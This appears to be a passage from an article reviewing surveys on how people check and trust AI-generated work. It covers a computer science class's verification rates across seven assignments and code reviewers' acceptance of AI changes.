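It's hard to say how worrying the 35% is. Some people may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the ones the system already required, and the survey didn't record whether anyone skipped a check. Nobody measured how accurate the reports were, so the high trust may have been deserved.

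Even people who want to check may fall behind if AI produces ideas faster than anyone can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Better logs of how AI reached its hypotheses might help scientists choose which to test first, but scientists would still have to run the experiments.

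### One class, seven assignments

None of these surveys used the same trust question for users of code, text, image and audio tools. The closest comparison, *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (Nizamani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covers only computing. It surveyed 211 students on one course, using the same questions after each of seven assignments. Students could choose whether to use AI on each assignment, and those who did reported how they had checked its output.

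The share of students who tested the AI's output was 88% for an algorithms assignment, in which they wrote a program to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. It was 28% for a usability report that included design sketches and descriptions of typical users. Both assignments were homework, so a difference between homework and classwork can't explain the gap.

When students couldn't run a check, most still evaluated the work in other ways. On each of the seven assignments, between 71% and 82% used their own reasoning, with no significant difference between assignments. For the usability report, 56% also searched the web, the highest share for any assignment. At most 8% reported doing no checking on any given assignment.

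This is good evidence that the kind of work affects how people check it, since the same students answered the same questions. But the algorithms assignment required students to write tests, so the 88% partly reflects the instructions. The course also taught students to verify AI output, which may have made them reluctant to admit they hadn't. The students who chose to use AI also differed between assignments.

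The machine learning assignment doesn't fit a simple division between work that runs and work that doesn't. Students trained a spam filter they could run, but only 31% of those who used AI reported testing its output. A student may find it harder to say what the filter should do with a particular email than which items fit in a bag. Running a program is a much better check when the person knows what the result should be.

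### What best explains the answers

The artifacts people have explain how they check AI work better than how much they trust it. Students tested AI output when they had a program and an expected result, and searched the web more when they were writing a report. But code reviewers, who have diffs, tests and all the source code, still reported little initial trust in AI code. These surveys therefore give no good reason to think richer artifacts have made programmers more trusting than artists or scientists. Artifacts may even lower trust, perhaps usefully, by making mistakes easier to find.

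Stakes seem to explain more of what people will accept than ease of testing does. Reviewers readily accepted cleanup and hardly ever accepted security changes without an explanation, whoever the author was. But security code is also hard to test, so the survey can't fully separate the two factors, though the results for documentation help a little. Automated checks usually can't verify whether a manual is accurate, yet 67% of reviewers would accept an AI's changes to one, compared with 12% for a performance improvement, which a computer can measure. Mistakes in a manual probably do less harm, although a manual is also easier to read.

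There is less evidence than one might expect that expertise affects how people judge or check AI work. More experienced reviewers penalised AI code no more or less than others did. Among the scientists, those with more experience were more confident in their own ability but didn't use different methods of checking. All these comparisons are between people who can program, so they don't show how a patient checks a medical summary, or whether someone who can't read code can make any use of a diff.

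Professional identity is the explanation that best fits the creative workers' answers. Their wish for control is partly a wish for better artifacts, since editable layers would let an illustrator move a lamp. But no artifact can make a novelist feel that a chapter is their own work. Fear of colleagues' judgement explains any difference between fields less well, since 70% of the creative workers and 69% of the general workforce mentioned stigma or the judgement of their peers.

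The code reviewers also cared whether a person would answer for the work and be there to fix it, which a diff doesn't show. None of these explanations quite covers that concern. Unclear ownership was a reason to stop reviewing for 15% of them when a person had written the code and for 29% when an AI had. They were no more likely to want a named maintainer for AI changes than for human ones, but twice as many wanted the submitter of an AI change to state that they could explain and maintain it. Many also said they gave more help to people who had visibly made an effort, and some resented spending an hour on something that had taken the sender ten minutes.
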